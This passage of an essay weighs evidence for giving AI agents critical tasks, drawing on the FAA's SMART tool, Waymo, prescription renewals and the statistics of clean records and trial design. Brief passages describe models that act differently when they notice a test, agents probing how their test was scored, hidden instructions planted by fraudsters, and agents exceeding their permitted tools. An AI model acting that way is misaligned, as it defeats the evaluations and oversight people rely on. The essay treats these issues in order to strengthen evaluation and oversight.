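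The company's main evidence at the launch was that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That means four disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The error rate could be different, because the doctor may have been wrong in some of the four cases, and both may have been wrong in some of the 496. Urgent care is also different work from renewing a blood-pressure drug. The 99.2% figure doesn't show how often the system renews a drug that it should have stopped, or how often doctors' offices do the same when they renew prescriptions in a hurry, and Utah would need both rates to test B3.

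### Air traffic control

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a planning tool called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where congestion will build up, then recommends different routes or departure times. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning, not the generative AI that writes text. The software company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million.

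AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains that FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and forward recommendations to a command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them on to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers still keep the planes apart. SMART can't direct an aircraft or carry out any other action, so it isn't an agent. It is relevant here because people have the same argument about agents, and because millions of passengers depend on the system involved.

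FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying at the launch of the FAA's AI tool, "We slow roll this." It also notes that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

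In October, House members asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered their questions. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that they wanted to know what standards the tool had to meet in its 90-day evaluation before the FAA could expand it. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a group of lawmakers asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, the next week to identify how the FAA was measuring the tool's performance.

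The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its regional control centres on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day period. The agency credited the tool with helping to change the routes of 180 flights in those 50 days, which on average made each flight 10 minutes shorter and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. The figures don't include how many recommendations staff rejected or how many turned out badly. More importantly, they don't compare SMART with people, and an experienced planner might have found the same shorter routes for many of the 180 flights.

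### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted takeoffs nationwide for nearly five hours. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that excessive traffic had overwhelmed old equipment on the agency's communications network and made connections unstable at 17 of the 22 centres. According to CNA, lawmakers said 1.5 million passengers had their flights cancelled.

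The timing made people suspect SMART. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that evening that officials couldn't yet rule anything out, according to Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* The FAA has since ruled SMART out because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports. The agency and the tool's maker both have an interest in that conclusion, but the alternative explanation is detailed enough to be convincing. FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee that a technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas. The technician's first attempt failed, and he forced it through on the second. A flood of messages then overloaded the old copper lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains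 cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

Supporters of automation can cite this week as evidence for premise B1. A person made a risky change, an outdated network collapsed, and the AI tool played no part. Similar failures have disrupted flights at other times. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that an outage grounded flights nationwide in 2023 after contract workers accidentally deleted files. In September 2025, failed data lines stopped flights at both main Dallas airports for about five hours, and the FAA told CBS News that L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked. On the day SMART started, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a cable and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast.

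Sceptics can also cite that week's events. The outage began when someone pushed a change into a live critical system after a failed first attempt, and the FAA had just expanded a new tool across the same airspace before finishing its own test. Representative Hank Johnson connected the two at the hearing, saying, "We are beginning to confuse speed with progress." Sceptics can add that when the network failed, controllers and pilots used the remaining radios and radar to land about 3,500 aircraft safely. The existing process failed often, but this time the failure was bounded, as premise A1 requires, and caused delays instead of collisions.

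Both sides describe the week accurately. SMART didn't cause the network failure, and the FAA did act hastily. But neither fact shows how good SMART's route recommendations are.

Nobody answered that question at the hearing on 1 December. Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. According to MeriTalk, Bedford didn't name one, but replied that a safety officer was working with the team and that the tool was separate from the controllers' systems. He said the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes. He also described a storm that forced 19 flights to divert, and said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners avoid it. Even if that is true, it is much weaker evidence than a count of SMART's actual results.

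SMART's separation from the controllers' systems is a good reason to expect that a bad recommendation won't cause a collision, but it gives no reason to expect good recommendations. Bedford's answer would have been adequate if he had claimed only that SMART was safe to try. But he was defending a national expansion halfway through a trial, and the trial's results matter for that.

### From taxis to general-purpose agents

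The systems differ in what they may do alone, which limits what each result can show.

| System | What it may do without a person's approval | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Drive | Average human drivers in the same areas |
| MASAI's screening software | Choose whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Two radiologists for every scan |
| Penda's adviser | Give a warning | Clinicians without the adviser |
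| Doctronic in Utah | Renew listed prescriptions | Doctors' plans in 500 urgent-care cases |
| SMART | Make a recommendation | Nobody, in the results that the FAA announced |

Only Waymo's cars both act on their own and have been compared with people on a large scale, with the results checked by outsiders. Their record is enough to refute the claim that no machine should ever do a critical task without a person approving each step. Anyone who holds that view has to justify accepting several times as many injuries on the same streets.

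Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about a company's plan to let a language-model agent manage its database, because such results don't generalize well even within driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that theirs may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo hasn't yet driven. Cruise, a rival that also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, stopped in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's safety doesn't guarantee that of another robotaxi in the same city, let alone that of an agent with a different design and a different job.

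Driving also suits this kind of test. A crash is easy to recognise, companies have to report it, and decades of police records show how often people crash. For most office work, nobody has counted the human errors, and people may disagree about whether a given result is an error. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, while a general-purpose agent can do anything its tools allow, such as emailing a customer or deleting a backup, and text written by a stranger may lead it to do so.

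The gap shrinks as an agent's job gets narrower. A shop whose agent only issues refunds under £50 could compare the agent's error rate with that of its staff. Renewing a listed prescription is similar, since the system either renews the drug or refers the patient to a doctor. Waymo's example is useful here because it shows what a company can demonstrate by keeping the task fixed and counting every failure over a long enough period. But the shop would still have to count its own agent's failures, because results from a taxi, or even from the same language model in another shop with different rules, wouldn't apply.

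Waymo's problems may carry over to other agents more readily than its successes. Many companies plan to have agents hand difficult cases to a person, which works as long as only a few arrive at a time. If a supplier changes its invoice format overnight, every copy of an agent may ask for help the next morning, as Waymo's taxis did during the power outage. The school bus incidents also show the risk of measuring only harm. A company that counts only refunds that cost it money will miss an agent that breaks the rules without causing a loss, until a later violation does harm.

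## What evidence would settle the question

Traffic injuries are common enough that Waymo could show its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Many of the failures that matter in critical work are much rarer, and the rarer a failure is, the more cases an agent has to handle before a clean record is good evidence that it is reliable.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an agent has done n tasks without a failure, and each task carried the same independent chance of failure, p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, look for the p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

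(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that nobody saw in a drug's trials.

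A hospital that wants to show that a dosing agent seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000 therefore needs 30,000 doses without serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the hospital needs 47,000 doses.

Good agents will often fail this test. An agent that seriously harms one patient in 20,000 is twice as safe as the hospital requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 doses without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 134,000. Requiring zero failures protects patients from bad agents, but it also rejects many that meet the hospital's standard.

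Confirming that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, two papers showed that such testing is impractical for the software in aircraft and other dangerous systems. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time.

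*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how likely a program is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. If all we know is that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

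The aviation target is still sensible. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But regulators can't confirm by testing alone that an aircraft meets the target. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics conceded that it couldn't fully verify the software.

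Anyone who defends premise A1 by pointing to aviation can't reject an agent merely because nobody has run it for 340,000 years, but they can fairly ask for the kinds of evidence that aviation uses instead. Littlewood and Strigini's list of such evidence includes simple designs and small changes to already trusted designs. A large AI model isn't simple, and its next version may differ from it in ways that nobody chose.

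Driving is a more hopeful case. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

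By June 2026, a decade later, the cars of Waymo, the leading company, had driven 271 million miles. That is only about the minimum distance needed to assess the risk of deaths, and the minimum assumes that nobody dies. Waymo's record therefore still provides little evidence about that risk.

### Telling an agent from the staff

Those who accept premise B2 care less about an absolute limit than about whether the agent is better than the existing process. If the process has an error rate of p₁ and the agent p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

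7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common choices, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's power). The last column below is for a company that makes 10,000 payments a month and gives half of them to the agent.

| Existing process | Agent | Cases in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | About a month |
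| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 9 months |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 | 8 years |

A company whose staff make many mistakes can find out within weeks whether an agent halves the number. This takes longer when staff make fewer mistakes, so B3 is easiest to prove on the tasks where B1 is most obviously true. Littlewood and Strigini thought surgeons, for example, fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

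Small improvements take a lot of testing to prove at any error rate. The second row of the table shows an agent that is 10% better than the staff, the margin at which Kalra and Groves would have let driverless cars onto the road. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would have to drive 215 billion miles to show that its cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, a figure they call "almost ludicrous".

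A test that needs fewer cases would show only that the agent isn't much worse than the staff. If the staff err 1% of the time and the agent 0.5%, about 1,200 cases per group would usually be enough to rule out that the agent's error rate is higher by half a percentage point or more. But some agents that make more mistakes than the staff would pass this test. It suits a refund desk that saves a lot of money by using an agent, but it would be hard to defend to hospital patients.

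### What weakens the count

All these figures depend on three assumptions, each of which is doubtful for agents: that the cases are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the agent behaves in the test as it will at work.

Test cases are often variations of one another. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials that had treated young children's teeth, often several times, and found no harm from the treatment. Because a child who tolerates one treatment will probably tolerate the next, the paper recalculated the upper limit on the rate of harm for several degrees of similarity, up to the extreme where all of a child's treatments count as one. Suppose a developer tests a dosing agent on 30,000 cases by inventing 300 patients and varying each of them 100 times, and the agent makes no errors. If the results for each patient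 have a correlation of 0.5, the test provides only as much evidence as about 600 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200.

Failures can also cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed California's records of test cars dropping out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after they allowed for clustering, the decline could easily have been due to chance.

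*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a December 2025 email in which Strigini defended RAND's conclusion about how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they are safe. He stressed that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. For example, a dosing agent that a hospital tested on adults in summer will be used on different patients in flu season, and its clean record covers only the patients in the test.

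Fraudsters create a worse problem because they choose what to send the agent, so even a long record of handling ordinary invoices doesn't show how easily they could fool it. An agent might obey only one in 10,000 of the hidden instructions that strangers send it. If each attempt costs a penny, a fraudster can expect to succeed after spending £100, and can then send the same message to every other copy of the agent.

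Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If an agent is more careful when it notices a test, adding more test cases won't help, because they will measure only how it behaves under observation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test was scored, so developers can't treat this as a remote possibility.

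The last problem is that the tested version may not be on sale for long. The nine-month comparison in the table would outlast several of 2026's leading models. Pan and colleagues want engineers to treat every update as a repair, with its own version number and fresh tests, and to compare failure rates before and after. A repair can also do harm, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can tell how bad the damage could be without running the repaired program for a long time.

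Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for judging a new product by its supplier's history instead of by new tests. If all of the last n products from one method met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions in a row, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%. That may be enough for an agent that issues small refunds, but a hospital would be accepting a one-in-twelve chance that its new dosing agent is below standard.

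### Evidence that needs fewer cases

Hospitals rely on a newly hired pharmacist's degree and licence, and on long experience of other pharmacists with the same training. They don't require the pharmacist to dispense 30,000 doses without error first. Defenders of agents can ask for agents to be judged the same way, and this is statistically sound in principle, because prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed.

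How much an earlier record reduces the testing depends on how alike the old and new cases are. Pharmacists resemble one another in ways that hospitals understand, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between two pieces of software. If the previous version of an agent handled 30,000 doses without serious harm, one person might count half of them towards the new version and ask for only 15,000 more. Another might count none, and neither could prove the other wrong. The conclusion can also rest almost entirely on prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a buyer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. The test adds almost no evidence, so the buyer must already believe the odds are about even before it starts.

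Near misses are more useful because they are more common. Suppose the agent proposes 60 dangerous doses in 30,000, a pharmacist catches nine in ten, and a limit on the pump stops nine in ten of the rest. On average, fewer than one patient would receive a dangerous dose, which is too few to measure a rate. But the 60 proposals are enough to estimate that 0.2% of the agent's proposals are dangerous, give or take a quarter of that. Since one in a hundred of those would get past both checks, the estimated rate of harm is one in 50,000. The harm estimate is wrong if the pharmacist and the pump tend to miss the same doses. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Pan and colleagues make this point about test cars, where a driver who doesn't see a hazard doesn't take over and so can't record it.

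Engineers can also aim tests at known weak points. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: running more cases, giving the system difficult or hostile inputs, and making its surroundings worse, for example by breaking its tools. Suppose patients with failing kidneys account for 2% of a hospital's cases but most of the risk. If the system passes 3,000 tests on such patients without a failure, the results indicate that it fails on at most about one in 1,000 of them, which adds at most one in 50,000 to the overall failure rate. The system still needs separate testing on the other 98% of patients, because the hospital may be wrong about where the risk lies.

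Some agents are easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If it handled one a day, and testing each input took a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 16 months. An agent that sets one dose at a time is closer to this exception. If each dose takes it five minutes, 100 copies could work through 30,000 stored cases in 25 hours.

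Pharmacists must then decide which of the 30,000 answers were right. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person working full time. For many office tasks, testing will be limited mainly by the number of people who can mark the results.

### A trial both sides could accept

Evidence gathered outside real work is limited. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. A trial therefore has to give the agent authority in small steps.

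Suppose a hospital group gives 200,000 doses a year and wants an agent to set some of them. Before the trial, sceptics and defenders write down what the agent will do, such as setting doses of twelve listed drugs for adults. They define a wrong dose as one outside the range a panel of pharmacists accepts, and grade wrong doses by the harm they could do. They agree to compare the whole existing process with the whole new one, including checks. They also set a threshold, for example that the new process must let through at most half as many wrong doses as the existing one.

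If the sides leave any definition until the results are in, each can choose the one that favours it. Drug researchers already settle such things in advance. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule of three to calculate that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few patients to have liver problems anyway, so they also planned a control group treated over the same period, and fixed how much worse the painkiller group's results could be than the control group's.

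The control group has to be current because people's performance changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have been far more dangerous than the drivers of 2013.

Serious errors need a separate threshold. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a good average.

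The agent starts in shadow mode, where it sets doses for real patients but nobody acts on those doses. A second pharmacist checks them as if they were real orders, so the trial measures the whole new process. The panel then judges the doses without knowing which process chose them. If 0.1% of doses are still wrong after the existing process and 0.05% after the new one, the comparison needs 47,000 doses. Because both processes handle every patient, the hospital group can finish in under three months.

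It can also spare the panel most of the judging, because a dose on which the two processes agree can't favour either of them. If they disagree on 3% of doses, the panel needs to judge about 1,400 cases instead of 47,000. It should still judge a random sample of the rest, in case both processes are making the same mistake.

Serious errors will take longer to study. If they are a tenth as common, the group would need 470,000 doses and more than two years. Ten similar groups that shared one protocol and one version of the agent could finish in under three months. A single hospital can't settle the question of serious errors, which worries sceptics most, and a hundred hospitals would waste their effort if each ran a small trial with its own definitions.

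Shadow mode can't show how staff behave once they depend on the agent. So in the next stage the agent sets real doses, but only of drugs for which the next dose can correct a mistake. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend requiring human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in the field.

This stage needs a stopping rule. In the first 10,000 real doses, an agent that meets the standard would make about five errors. If the hospital pauses the trial at the eleventh error, it will stop such an agent only about 1.4% of the time but will catch 88% of agents that make errors three times as often. The hospital should also pause the trial after any serious error of a kind nobody predicted, whatever the count.

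Stopping early to declare success is riskier, because a company that checks its results five times during a trial and stops as soon as the results pass the usual 5% test has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The protocol should allow few checks or require stronger evidence at each one.

If the agent passes, the hospital adds drugs and patient groups one at a time, each with its own period in shadow mode. A new version of the model also goes back to shadow mode. The hospital can first test it on the stored cases, which the panel has already marked, so an obvious decline would show up within days. The hospital then needs fresh cases, because the old ones may have leaked into the model's training data and don't include this year's drugs.

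Neither the seller nor the hospital managers who want the savings should appoint the panel. Its members need the full records, including the agent's attempts to use tools it wasn't permitted to use, and the right to publish without the seller's approval. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't have that right.

The table shows how each side should respond to some possible results.

| Result | What sceptics should accept | What defenders should accept |
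|---|---|---|
| Half as many wrong doses, and serious errors below the agreed limit | A2 is false for these drugs, this version and this level of authority | The result doesn't extend to other tasks |
| Half as many wrong doses, but several serious errors with no pattern | The agent is better on ordinary errors | B3 fails, because the errors are worse in kind |
| Most errors fall in one recognisable group of patients | The agent can treat everyone else | People should keep treating that group |
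| The agent beats the doctors, but the new process as a whole is no better | Nothing changes | The hospital has no safety reason to switch |
| The agent tries to exceed its authority in shadow mode | Nothing changes | The trial stops until someone has closed the route |
| No serious errors, but too few doses to reach the limit | The clean record counts for something | It doesn't yet meet the agreed standard |

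A sceptic who wouldn't be persuaded by the result in the first row must object to agents doing this work at all, and should argue for that directly. A defender who would dismiss the result in the second row as bad luck isn't open to evidence either.

### Safety cases, evaluators and audits

Parts of this design already exist. Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They do so partly because testing alone isn't enough to show this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but includes the caveat that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

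Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI, the reliability case, and fill one in for California's test cars. It states what the cars are for, where and when they drove, what counts as a failure, how to measure it, where the data come from, how monitoring continues, and what the evidence doesn't cover. They want a company to write one before it gives an agent more authority. The FAA expanded SMART across the country without naming a benchmark that the tool had met, and a reliability case would have made that omission obvious. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and a well-written argument can hide how little data supports it, so someone intent on finding flaws needs to review it.

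Outside evaluators could be such readers. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could check things a hospital can't, such as whether a model recognises when it is being tested or how a new version differs from the last. They could not supply the hospital's error rate, which depends on its own patients, records and staff. Both promises are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings.

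Laws such as those in Illinois and California can make audits mandatory rather than voluntary, but an audit is only evidence about what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan may well uncover neglect, but a developer can follow its plan perfectly and still sell a model that misreads kidney results. For critical tasks, a more useful audit would examine one agent in one job and check how its work was marked, how many cases were tested and which version was used.

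Incident reports are the other missing evidence, and they are easy to misread. In the California records, Waymo's cars dropped out of self-driving mode 224 times and those of its competitor Zoox 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's. Drug regulators likewise warn in their guidance against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in.

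California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to say how many tasks their agents had attempted. Without that number, the state can't tell whether a hundred reports came from a dangerous agent or from a safe one that millions of people use. Pan and colleagues conclude that today's collections of AI incidents can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often. Adding the number of tasks, the version and the severity to each report would take developers little work, since their software already logs most of it.

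Kalra and Paddock suggest that regulators plan for this kind of learning from the start, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and rules that change with the results. Permission to use an agent could then expire on a set date, and the company would have to show its counts to renew it.

### What data can't decide

A good trial can show how often each process fails, how bad the observed failures were, whether they cluster in recognisable cases and how many of them the checks catch. No experiment can show how much confidence to require, because that depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous agent than to delay a safe one. All the figures for clean records above use 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would cut the dosing agent's test from 30,000 clean doses to about 7,000. Requiring 99% would raise it to 46,000.

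People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result without making a mistake. Suppose the existing process seriously harms one patient in 5,000 and the agent has seriously harmed nobody in 10,000 doses. An agent no better than the staff would have a 14% chance of doing that. The best guess for the agent's rate of harm is well below the staff's rate, but the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, which is above it. Someone who thinks a new method must be shown to be no worse than the old one will wait for another 5,000 doses without serious harm, which would bring the limit down to the staff's rate. Someone who favors neither method at the outset will switch now, because the existing process harms patients in the meantime.

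Both sides could agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about who should bear the risk. The patients in the first real stage face an agent whose worst errors nobody has seen yet, while later patients get most of the benefit. A hospital can ask for their consent, but a bank that tries out a payment agent rarely asks its customers, and the people on the road beside a driverless taxi have no say. Some people would also accept a slightly higher rate of harm to have a doctor who can explain a decision and be held responsible for it. They could use a trial to estimate roughly how many more injuries that preference would lead to.
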